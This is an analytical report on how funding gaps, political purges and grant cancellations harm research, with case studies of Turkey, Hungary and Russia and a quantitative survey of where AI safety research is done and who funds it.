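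In single-grant laboratories without a funding interruption, the share of people with no U.S. earnings rose from 4 percent just before the grant ended to 12 percent five years later. An interruption added 3 percentage points to that increase overall, 6 points for doctoral students and postdocs, and close to zero for professors. In laboratories with more than one R01, an interruption had no measurable effect on anyone's employment.

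About half of the people who dropped out of American employment because of a funding gap were missing from the 2020 census and had probably left the country. Among students and postdocs, the share was about 70 percent. Almost none of these trainees were still publishing. The chemists who fled Germany in the 1930s mostly continued their research elsewhere, but these young scientists seem to have stopped doing research altogether. The database covers only biomedical papers, so it would miss someone who moved to another science.

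People whose grants were delayed and who kept working in the United States earned about 20 percent less than colleagues whose grants arrived on time. They were more likely to move to another university but no more likely to move to industry.

Across the whole workforce, the damage is modest. A fifth of grants had a gap, and each gap raised the share of people no longer working in the country by 3 percentage points. Gaps therefore account for 0.6 points of the overall 12.5 percent, or about 5 percent of the total. This figure includes only gaps that occurred, so it leaves out a postdoc who leaves because the grant might be late if the money then comes on time.

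Computing laboratories also pay students and postdocs from grants, so a funding gap would probably push out junior people first there too. But computer scientists who leave a university can often find well-paid jobs in industry, so their earnings would probably not fall, and fewer of them would leave the country or give up research. Those jobs might also lead more of them to leave universities, and would make it harder for universities to get them back.

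A laboratory with several funders is better protected. An AI safety group that has both an NSF grant and money from a charity such as Open Philanthropy may be able to move salaries from one to the other, as the medical laboratories with a second R01 did, but a group that relies on one federal grant cannot. Universities sometimes lend money to cover a gap, but the professors whom Tham and colleagues interviewed said the sums were usually too small to save jobs. A grants administrator said universities were more willing to pay for equipment than for salaries.

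Short gaps did at least as much harm as long ones. Delays of 30 to 90 days raised the share of people without American jobs by 4.5 percentage points, while longer delays raised it by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two figures is not reliable, because the study included only 182 interrupted renewals in single-grant laboratories and a longer wait is unlikely to do less damage. The safer conclusion is that much of the harm happens in the first few weeks, when a professor whose grant has lapsed has to decide about salaries without knowing whether the money will come in one month or never.

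A late grant can still pay for the project, but it cannot bring back someone who has taken another job, and a new student or technician needs time to learn the work. The delays at NSF since 2025 carry the same risk, even for grants that the agency eventually pays in full. One professor told the economists about a technician who began looking for another job because the renewal of a grant was uncertain. NIH renewed the grant, but the technician had already left.

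## Dismissals and lost independence in Turkey, Hungary and Russia since 2016

Delayed grants in the United States pushed out junior researchers a few at a time. Turkey's government dismissed thousands of academics by name within two years. Hungary's government left most academics in their jobs but changed who controlled their institutions. Russia lost most of its Western research partners within weeks of invading Ukraine. In all three countries, academics worked in an international job market and published in international journals, as American researchers do now.

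### Turkey's emergency decrees

Part of the Turkish army tried and failed to overthrow the government on 15 July 2016. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher living in the United States, and declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. Gülen's movement, which denies any part in the coup, ran schools and universities in many countries. Physics Today's *Turmoil in Turkey hits science* describes how officials and many secular Turks saw these institutions as training grounds for people loyal to Gülen. The government therefore presented the purge that followed as a matter of national security.

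The first decree, on 23 July, closed 15 universities. As a result, 2,808 academics lost their jobs and 65,000 students had to find new universities, according to figures from Turkey's Council of Higher Education cited in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *23,427 academics affected by state of emergency in Turkey*. The centre is an advocacy group founded by exiled Turkish journalists, and the number in the report's title covers everyone "affected", a much broader group than those dismissed. Later decrees dismissed people by name, without a hearing, and barred them from public employment.

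Between 2016 and 2018, Turkey's government dismissed more than 8,000 academics from state universities, according to *The aftereffects of mass dismissals and detentions of academics at Turkish universities* (2021). They included 3,452 of the country's 60,385 professors, or 5.7 percent, a much smaller share than German universities lost in 1933 and 1934.

The decrees also cancelled the passports of the people they dismissed, and the government began to lift these restrictions only in 2018. Most German scholars could at least continue their work abroad, but many Turkish ones could neither work at a state university nor legally leave to take a post elsewhere, so both Turkey and other countries lost research they would have done.

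On 10 January 2016, before the coup, 1,128 academics published a petition calling for an end to the fighting between the army and Kurdish militants in the south-east. The signatories, known as the Academics for Peace, later numbered more than 2,000. Prosecutors charged them with spreading terrorist propaganda, and about 400 lost their posts, according to *'Academics for Peace'*, a report by the Istanbul news site Bianet. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s Academics for Peace renews calls for reinstatement a decade after dismissals* puts the number at 549, after further pressure from administrators.

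In July 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that convicting the signatories had violated their freedom of expression. The ruling affected the criminal trials but did not restore anyone's job. A state commission that heard appeals against dismissal took nearly five years to reject the signatories' appeals. Bianet counted four reinstatements among the 400, or 1 percent. That rate applies only to the signatories, since the government dismissed most other academics over alleged links to Gülen.

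Winning in court often did not secure a dismissed academic's job. The Council of Higher Education refused to carry out some rulings, according to Duvar English's *Despite court rulings, Turkish Council of Higher Education refusing to reinstate*. Two medical academics at Akdeniz University, Taha Karaman and Hafize Öztürk Türkmen, went back to work after winning their case, but an appeals court then overturned the ruling. Gül Köksal returned to Kocaeli University after nine and a half years, according to Bianet's *Academic dismissed over ‘Peace Declaration’ reinstated after nearly 10 years*. By then, any doctoral student working with Köksal in 2016 would have finished elsewhere or given up.

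### Why Turkish publications recovered so quickly

*The aftereffects of mass dismissals* also counted scientific papers from Turkish state universities:

| Year | Papers | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 38,825 | |
| 2015 | 47,073 | +21.2% |
| 2016 | 52,168 | +10.8% |
| 2017 | 47,940 | −8.1% |
| 2018 | 52,171 | +8.8% |
| 2019 | 56,800 | +8.9% |

Turkey's academic output fell in 2017, returned to its 2016 level a year later and then reached a record high. Chemistry World's *Turkish crackdown takes toll on academic output* (2017) had reported a much larger fall, of 28 percent since the coup. That figure may have been so high because databases take months to add new papers, so counts for recent periods are incomplete.

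The study estimated the loss by extending the growth between 2014 and 2015 in a straight line, and found that output in 2018 was 27 percent below that line. But two years are a weak basis for a forecast, and 2015 was an unusually good year. If the number of papers had grown by 7 percent a year from 2014, which is closer to the earlier trend, Turkey would have published about 54,500 in 2019, fewer than it actually did. The counts are therefore consistent with either a loss of about a quarter of output or no lasting loss.

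Publication lags explain part of the apparent resilience, because 2017 was the first full year in which the damage could appear. Incentives to publish probably contributed too. Shortly before the coup, the government had begun paying academics bonuses that depended partly on their publications, and those who kept their posts still needed papers for promotion.

These incentives reward the number of papers more than their value. In Times Higher Education's *Turkey crackdown ‘will have knock-on effect’ for research quality* (2019), one scholar argued that fear had turned researchers away from creative and critical work, and that "bad science" was close to driving out good. This is one person's judgement, but paper counts can't be used to check it because they include cautious and bold papers equally.

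Of 271 physiologists at 65 Turkish institutions, 31 lost their posts under the decrees. Universities later hired 31 new assistant professors, which restored the headcount, but average output grew by only 5.1 percent in the next period, after growing by 29.6 percent between 2009–2012 and 2013–2016. The dismissed physiologists had been cited more often than their colleagues, and their output fell by 44 percent. These percentages are rough because only 31 people were dismissed, but they fit the German pattern, in which a department could replace the people it had lost and still be weaker.

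### Hungary's new owners for its universities

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary relied on legislation. In April 2017 parliament passed a law requiring foreign universities to teach in their home country as well as in Hungary, and to operate under an agreement between the two governments. In practice the law threatened Central European University (CEU), a graduate university in Budapest founded in 1991 by George Soros, whom Orbán treated as a political enemy. The government said it was ending an unfair privilege, because CEU awarded American degrees without teaching in America.

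CEU moved its degree programmes to Vienna in 2019. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020, after the move, that the law was illegal. *A CEU nyitott a budapesti visszatérésre, de nem költözne vissza teljesen Bécsből* (Német, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444, reported that CEU employed 476 people in Vienna, where all its teaching takes place, and 312 in Budapest, most of them administrators. The university has more than 1,400 students from 103 countries. Its move took its teaching out of Hungary, with little loss to Europe as a whole.

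Also in 2019, the government transferred the Hungarian Academy of Sciences' research institutes to a separate body, later called HUN-REN. In Magyar Nemzet's *Despite Obstruction By A Tisza-Island Group* (2025), an official defended the new system as "genuine autonomy" and research in the nation's interest. HUN-REN argued that its institute directors already had full professional and financial autonomy, that most of its governing board belonged to the Academy, and that a return to the old model would remove oversight. These arguments address complaints about daily interference, but not the government's power to reorganise the whole network. The government used that power again when it moved four humanities and social science centres to a university in Budapest, despite a unanimous protest from the Hungarian Academy of Sciences (2025).

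In the third change, between 2019 and 2021, Hungary's government handed most state universities to foundations, also called public interest trusts, saying this would free the universities from rigid state rules and make them more competitive. The trusts' board members had strong links to the government, lifelong terms and little oversight, according to Science|Business' *Commission unlocks Erasmus cash*. In December 2022 the EU barred the trusts and their universities from new grants under Horizon Europe, its main research programme, and Erasmus+, which pays for exchanges.

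Some of the harm to Hungarian science came from a foreign funder's response to the loss of independence. Tamas Ruppert, co-chair of the Hungarian Young Academy, told Science|Business that researchers elsewhere became reluctant to include Hungarian partners, and that young scientists had to keep explaining that the problem was their university's status and not their ability. Portfolio's *Újranyílik Európa a magyar egyetemek előtt* (2026) reports that researchers at universities without a trust suffered too, because the damage to Hungary's reputation spread to the whole profession. These accounts come from people who wanted the funding ban lifted, and they include no count of lost projects.

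### What Hungary had reversed by December 2026

Orbán lost the election of April 2026 after 16 years in power. Just over two weeks later, before the new government took office, the authorities approved CEU's 2024 request for its Budapest site to count as a research institution, according to Népszava's *Mégis visszatérhet Budapestre a CEU* (2026). CEU needed this status to bring researchers from outside Europe to Hungary on long-term visas.

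The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, promised to phase out the trusts. Six universities had challenged the EU funding ban, and on 30 September the EU's General Court rejected their case (Κωστάκη, *Το ΓΔΕΕ επικυρώνει πάγωμα ευρωπαϊκών κονδυλίων για ουγγρικά πανεπιστήμια*, 2026). But two weeks later the Council of the EU lifted the restrictions because Hungary had changed its laws. The government expects its universities to rejoin both programmes in spring 2027, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026).

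The institutes are also on their way back to the Academy. In July, the Hungarian Academy of Sciences (2026) published a plan that covers about 5,000 employees and was meant to become law by the end of October. Ancsy (2026) reported in *Benyújtották a tudományos kutatóhálózat kapcsolatos törvények módosítását a parlamentnek* that the bill reached parliament only in mid-November. The bill also brings back the four centres that had gone to the university.

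The legal obstacle to CEU's return has mostly gone, but the university has spent seven years establishing itself in Vienna and will not move back entirely. Its acting rector, Carsten Schneider, says it is doing well there and would expand in Budapest only if teaching did not suffer and students did not have to commute between the cities. In early December the university was still consulting its staff and students and had made no decision, according to Molnár (2026), in *Visszatérésre készülhet a CEU, már zajlanak a belső egyeztetések*.

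Rejoining Horizon Europe will not restore the lost projects at once either. István Kenesei, a member of the Academy, told Science|Business that researchers first have to form new consortia, the international teams that apply for EU grants, and then wait for reviewers to assess their proposals.

### Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day MIT ended its partnership with Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow it had helped found, and Germany's main research organisations froze cooperation with Russian state institutions. The EU suspended Russian participation in Horizon Europe the following week. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, let its agreement with Russia expire in November 2024. Several hundred scientists lost access, but CERN kept working with an international nuclear institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

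Foreign institutions made these breaks in response to the war, so they were not a Russian attack on universities, but the Russian government also made independent work more dangerous. In March 2022 it introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army, and justified the law as protection against lies in wartime. In 2022 and 2023 it arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk for treason. Their colleagues protested in an open letter that the institute had checked the researchers' papers and talks for secret material. If a published paper can lead to a treason charge, researchers are safer not publishing in international journals.

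In January 2024 the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe counted at least 2,500 scientists who had left Russia since it invaded Ukraine. The true number is probably higher, because the count relied on ORCID, a public register where researchers list their employers, and many never update their entries. The 2,500 were less than 1 percent of Russia's roughly 340,000 researchers, but those who left probably had the best contacts abroad and may have accounted for a larger share of papers and students.

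In December 2022 Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the workforce of Russian IT companies, had left that year and not returned. He said most still worked for Russian firms from abroad. The total includes programmers and support staff as well as researchers, so it is a very poor measure of the effect on AI research. The breakup of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, is a clearer sign of that effect. Its Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept a group of engineers outside the country, who now run Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI.

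Paper counts are an even worse measure of the damage to research in Russia than in Turkey. In March 2022 the Russian government suspended rules that rewarded scientists for publishing in journals covered by the two main international databases. Any later fall in Russia's count therefore combines lost research with research that scientists published in domestic journals instead, which could make the damage look larger than it is. Turkey's publishing incentives may have made the damage there look smaller than it was.

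### Speed, visibility and reversal

| | Speed | What outsiders could see | What reversal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Two years of decrees | Names of the dismissed, in public lists | Courts whose rulings universities obey |
| Hungary | Several laws between 2017 and 2021 | New laws and boards, but few dismissals | New laws, then partners' trust |
| Russia | Foreign partners left within weeks | Announcements by partners, but few reliable counts of emigrants | Agreement from abroad as well as from Moscow |

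Hungary's government took years to damage the country's universities, but its successor was able to undo much of the law behind that damage within months because most researchers still had their posts. In Turkey, hardly anyone returned to work even after a favourable ruling from the highest court, because each dismissed academic had to win a separate case against institutions that did not want them back.

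Hungary's loss of independence is also the hardest of the three to measure, because few academics were dismissed. The EU acted on the basis of who sat on the boards and how members could be removed. A foreign government that relied on another country's AI evaluations would have to examine the testers' independence in a similar way, and doubts about it could end the cooperation even if the tests were sound and no tester had been dismissed.

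Easy movement between countries allowed CEU to survive its expulsion, and it now helps the university attract American students. Schneider says applications from the United States have risen sharply since Donald Trump's measures against universities, and Americans are now the largest national group in CEU's master's programmes, at about 10 percent.

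## Where AI safety research came to be done, 2015 to 2026

Turkish, Hungarian and Russian universities had done research for generations before politics damaged it. AI safety research is much younger, and companies, charities, government institutes and foreign universities do it alongside American universities. How much the United States could lose depends on how much of the field is in its universities. Nobody has measured that share directly, but counts of papers, people and money allow a rough estimate.

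### From a few institutes to a large field

Before 2015, hardly anyone worked on AI safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, lists only nine from 2005 to 2013. Most of the early work was theoretical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American charity, studied the mathematics of idealised decision-makers.

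In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks to humanity, held a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on AI. Open Philanthropy began funding the field around the same time. Its spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, although $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million over two years to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which opened in 2016, and in 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to found a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

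The work became more experimental around 2020, when many researchers concluded that powerful AI would probably come from large neural networks. They needed real models to study, and companies had the best ones. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has the most recorded events of any organisation in the database's latest period. The British and American governments set up AI testing institutes in 2023.

Some early institutions disappeared without any political attack. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. A month later OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. Yet founders started 24 safety organisations in 2024, more than in any other year. Many had five people or fewer.

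The database covers recent years in much more detail than early ones, so counting its events overstates the field's growth. Counts of published papers are more reliable.

### What the papers cover

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count posted in July 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as being about AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or AI's general abilities.

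| Year | Share about safety | Papers about safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, but the other two conferences accepted a third more safety papers than all three had in 2025.

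Over the whole period, nearly half the safety papers were about interpretability or alignment training:

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Resistance to inputs designed to fool a model | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Oversight of work too difficult for people to check | 164 | 7% |
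| Tests for dangerous abilities | 55 | 2% |
| Ten smaller subjects | 212 | 9% |

Conferences are a poor guide to some of these subjects. Testing organisations often publish their results as reports, and much safety research appears only in workshop papers, preprints and blog posts. The count includes only nine papers in eight years on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The researchers who made the count therefore advise treating it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. The count also gives every paper equal weight, however little the paper bears on serious risks, and the line between safety and neighbouring subjects is blurred.

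A broader definition gives a very different trend. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety. These have made up about 8 percent of papers at the main general conferences since 2019. If the broad category kept its share while the narrow one grew 25-fold, many of the new safety authors may have come from neighbouring subjects, or may be describing similar work in new terms. In either case, much of the field's capacity was already in ordinary computer science departments before it was called AI safety.

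### Who writes the papers

Most safety papers now come from outside the organisations that built the field. The July 2026 count covered links between papers and a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 there was a link for 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved, or 16 percent, compared with five of nine in 2019. Over those seven years, papers with a link increased by 145 and papers without one by 800. The count's estimated miss rate is about a tenth of the links, which would add fewer than 20 papers to the 150.

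Many of the other 804 papers probably come from universities in China or Europe, or from companies that were not on the list. Some of the 150 linked papers also come from American universities, because a Berkeley paper that thanks Open Philanthropy counts as linked. To estimate the share from American universities, we need data on where authors work.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy paid to found, publishes such data. ETO's *AI safety* covers articles in English from 2019 to 2024:

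| Country of at least one author | Share of safety articles | Share of the most cited | Growth, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% | 66% |
| China | 12% | 16% | 365% |
| Germany | 5% | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 6% | 119% |
| Canada | 3% | 4% | 137% |

These shares are too low because some articles lack information about where their authors work. The definition of AI safety is also very broad. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes research on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, which would cover much work on self-driving cars.

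ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes an earlier edition of the same data, in which American authors had a larger share, with 30 percent of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and 44 percent of the most cited. The lower share in the newer edition doesn't show a rapid American decline, because the change must come at least partly from ETO's methods or records. Thirty percent of 45,000 is about 13,500 articles, while the newer edition has only 11,829 American articles for a later period in which the field was growing.

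Stanford HAI reports an even sharper change at six conferences, where responsible AI papers by American authors fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while those by Chinese authors rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers this consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally. But a real halving in one year would be extraordinary, and a change in how the survey assigned papers to countries seems more likely to explain much of the drop. The pressure on American universities can explain very little of it, because researchers had done most of the work for the 2025 papers before that pressure began.

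Universities write most AI papers, but their share depends on the country and the subject. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. From 2022 to 2024, the senior author was at a university on 4,851 of these papers and at a company on 1,425, so universities led about three-quarters. Companies publish a larger share of AI papers in the United States, where Stanford HAI attributes 51 percent of 2024 publications to universities and 24 percent to industry. Government and non-profit bodies produced the rest.

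Multiplying the American share of safety papers (21 to 30 percent) by the university share (51 to 74 percent) gives a crude estimate that American universities produce 11 to 22 percent of them. That would be 110 to 220 of the 999 papers accepted in 2026. The true figure could be higher, because American authors have a larger share of highly cited articles than of all articles, and the same may hold for papers at selective conferences. ETO's ranking of institutions also suggests a higher figure. Five of the ten that published the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 were American universities, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646.

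According to a list from September 2025, about 600 people did technical work at AI safety organisations, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical questions. About 100 of the 600 were in groups at American universities. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that many people in universities work on safety without belonging to a group that calls itself a safety organisation. The researcher also thought the centre had about 18 technical staff, rather than the ten listed. The compiler accepted that the list left out people who make important contributions without working on safety full time.

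The conference papers support the objection. Hao and colleagues found that a typical foundation-model paper had five authors. If the same is true of the 804 safety papers without a link to a known organisation, those papers have about 4,000 author credits. Even if each person had worked on three of them, more than 1,300 people would have contributed to these papers alone, though many probably spend most of their time on other subjects. The papers are therefore better than the headcount for measuring how many people contribute to the field, but worse for measuring how many specialise in it.

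### Who pays

Governments seem to pay for most academic AI research that names a funder. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, checked the acknowledgements in papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Public or non-profit bodies funded 51 percent of the papers and companies funded 10 percent. The other 39 percent named no funder and probably include many papers by company employees, who have no grant to acknowledge.

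Hao and colleagues found that, among foundation model papers that identified a type of funder, 85 percent credited a government, 29 percent a company and 10 percent a foundation, with some crediting more than one. But only about 15 percent of the papers identified a type of funder, and researchers with government grants may be more careful to mention them, so the true share for governments is likely to be lower.

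Philanthropy has a larger role in AI safety research than in most of computer science. In the July 2026 count, 120 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, but they make up only about 5 percent of the total. Ten acknowledge the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequently named charity. Acknowledgements miss some of Open Philanthropy's influence, because it also funds whole organisations and people's early careers. Even so, if its funding stopped, most people who write safety papers for the main conferences would still have their salaries.

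The Genealogy database records about $764 million in individual grants and programmes since the field began, and concludes that governments overtook philanthropists as the main source around 2023. The largest public totals are for Britain's AI Security Institute ($159 million) and ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research ($74 million), followed by Canada ($36.5 million), the NSF ($20 million) and Australia ($19.7 million). The conclusion is uncertain because the totals leave out donors' overall budgets and pledges, and the British institute spends much of its money on its own staff. The totals also leave out companies' spending on their own safety teams.

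By this measure, the American government contributes little. NSF's $20 million is about 6 percent of the public money from these five sources, and about a quarter of the $81.7 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety in 2021. The figure leaves out ordinary computer science grants, which pay for students and laboratories that may later work on safety.

Private funding can also end suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety work between February and August 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to pay money back.

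### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

NSF has funded AI safety most directly through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. In 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects at 15 institutions. It did not publish how much of the money was philanthropic.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme had aims close to those of specialist safety organisations. Its page argues that tests on fixed examples give little assurance in dangerous settings, and calls for systems that can cope with "unknown unknowns". It also mentions interpretability as a way to find behaviour that testing from the outside would miss.

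Most of the winning projects dealt with physical systems or with machine learning in general. Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power grids, the University of Virginia on finding rare situations in which self-driving cars fail, and Princeton on a monitor that can intervene when a robot is about to act unsafely. Two projects were explicitly about generative AI. Harvard sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended, and UCLA worked with the University of Illinois on methods to check and restrict the output of such systems. A count of papers about the most advanced AI models would probably miss many of the results from the other nine.

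The partnership gave philanthropists access to NSF's reviewers and to departments outside the safety community. It gave NSF extra money for a subject that its usual programmes did not name. But it also means that private donors who fund safety research this way depend on a public agency working well.

NSF has since archived the programme's page and no longer invites applications there. It doesn't give a reason on the page, and agencies often close programmes when they have awarded the planned money, so the archiving is not evidence of political interference. Even if NSF had cancelled every grant, $10.9 million over several years would be a small part of what American universities spend on safety-related work.

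### What universities and companies each contribute

Papers from AI companies have more influence on average than papers from universities, as measured by citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six leading American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities produced 795 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies produced 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for this work than any of the universities. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22.

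Some of the difference in citations comes from subject matter and publicity, since people who use a famous model cite the paper that introduced it. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues still found that company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1 percent. If political attacks reduced the number of American university papers by a tenth, the field's best-known results might hardly change at first. But universities also provide training, independent checks and research on questions that don't earn money, all of which citations measure poorly.

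Training is the university role that is hardest to replace. Companies hire many university-trained researchers, and an earlier study cited by Gnewuch and Ruas found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics. About 68 percent held a PhD or were studying for one, and 71 percent worked in universities. The team recruited mainly from one conference, so the sample may not represent the field, but it suggests that much of the field passes through doctoral training. Fellowship programmes also train newcomers, often with mentors from universities and companies.

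Universities also connect organisations that otherwise work apart. *What Holds AI Safety Together?*, an analysis of co-authorship of 200 well-known safety papers from 2015 to 2025, found that elite universities were the most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more papers than any other institution but were much less connected. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60 percent of the best-connected quarter, and most of them had changed employers in mid-career. Other researchers pointed out that 200 papers is a small, hand-picked sample. The analysts accepted that universities may look more central than they are, for example if people on fellowships list the university where they are graduate students.

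Independent tests avoid the conflict of interest that companies have when they test their own models, but companies often make independent testing difficult. Stanford HAI found that 80 of 95 notable AI models released in 2025 came without their training code, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. University researchers are not always independent of companies. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Some university researchers also depend on companies for access to models, and Strauss and colleagues note that companies may require partners to get approval before publishing.

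The evidence on whether universities study unprofitable questions is mixed. In the comparison by Strauss and colleagues, universities had come to do almost all the research on bias, and they published 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' eight. But only 6 percent of the universities' generative AI papers dealt with the commercial and high-risk uses the team considered most neglected, against 4 percent of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues work for a project that campaigns for companies to disclose more, and they chose which subjects to call neglected. Still, the companies' record gives no reason to think that companies would take over these questions if American universities stopped studying them.

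Companies have far more computing power than universities. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 87 notable AI models in 2025 and universities produced one. Hao and colleagues found that a typical accepted paper on foundation models used four graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculations, while companies dominated research at the largest scale. Much useful safety work needs only a few chips, especially if researchers use open-weight models, which were the most common choice in the papers Hao and colleagues studied.

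Companies control their models, their training data and the records of how people use their systems, and money alone won't give universities access to any of these. This limits how much research universities lose to government budget cuts, because they could not have done work that needs those records anyway.

Companies and universities also work together. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, studied joint papers from two AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and found that universities led most of them. The joint papers were similar in content to other papers, so company involvement does not necessarily change the subject. A joint project can give a doctoral student access to a model that no university could build, while the company gets the student's time and ideas, and often a future employee. If universities admit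 fewer students, companies also have fewer of these partners.

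## The United States since January 2025: cancelled grants, new conditions and redirected money

Political pressure on American research began before January 2025. By the summer of 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the abuse of online services, had lost most of its staff after a congressional investigation and several lawsuits. No agency had cancelled its grants, so its decline would not have shown up in a count of cancelled grants.

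### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, founded the observatory in 2019. During the 2020 election its researchers worked with the University of Washington and other groups to track false claims about voting, and they alerted social media companies to posts that seemed to break their rules. In 2021 NSF gave Stanford and the University of Washington about $3 million, through a computing programme, to study how falsehoods spread. The observatory also worked on AI safety. In December 2023 one of its researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators, linked to about 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse.

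Republican politicians accused the observatory of helping the government censor conservatives. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford's records, and activists sued the researchers. Critics could fairly ask whether a federally funded group should report lawful speech to companies that could remove it. The researchers replied that the companies made their own decisions and had acted on only about a third of the reported posts.

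By June 2024 Stamos had stepped down, and Stanford had let research manager Renée DiResta's contract expire. The newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down after spending millions on lawyers. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory and said the child safety work would continue. The founding donations were also running out, so legal pressure was not the only cause. Later that month, after most of the team had left, the Supreme Court threw out a related case against the federal government because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials were responsible for the harm they alleged.

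People who evaluate AI models are vulnerable to the same kind of pressure. They regularly talk to companies and officials about products, and a committee that dislikes their conclusions can demand years of their emails. A large company can pay the legal bills, but a dozen university researchers funded by short-term donations usually can't.

### Cancelled grants and frozen universities

The second Trump administration cancelled grants because of their subject. In April 2025 NSF announced that it would end awards that did not fit its priorities, singling out research on misinformation and diversity. It argued that it should not fund work that could be used to restrict Americans' lawful speech, or projects that favoured some groups over others. By that summer it had cancelled more than 1,500 grants. The cancellations were a political attack rather than ordinary budget policy, because peer reviewers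 had already approved the projects and officials ended them over the politics of their subjects.

The administration also froze grants across whole universities, whatever the research was about. It said the universities had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment or had illegally considered race in admissions and hiring.

| University | Money withheld in 2025 | What followed that year |
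|---|---|---|
| Columbia | $400 million | Agreed to pay $221 million and accept an outside monitor |
| Harvard | More than $2.2 billion | Sued; a judge ruled the freeze illegal in September, and the government appealed |
| UCLA | $584 million | A judge ordered agencies to restore most of the grants |
| Northwestern | $790 million | Agreed to pay $75 million |
| Cornell | More than $250 million | Agreed to pay $30 million and spend $30 million on farm research |

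The government may withhold money from a university that breaks civil rights law, and some Jewish students had serious complaints. But the law requires an agency to hold a hearing first and limit the penalty to the programme at fault. Harvard's laboratories had no part in the alleged harassment, and the judge found that the government had used antisemitism as a pretext.

The freezes reached departments that do AI safety research. Harvard and UCLA, for example, had the two generative AI projects in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and the way the government chose its targets would not have protected either project.

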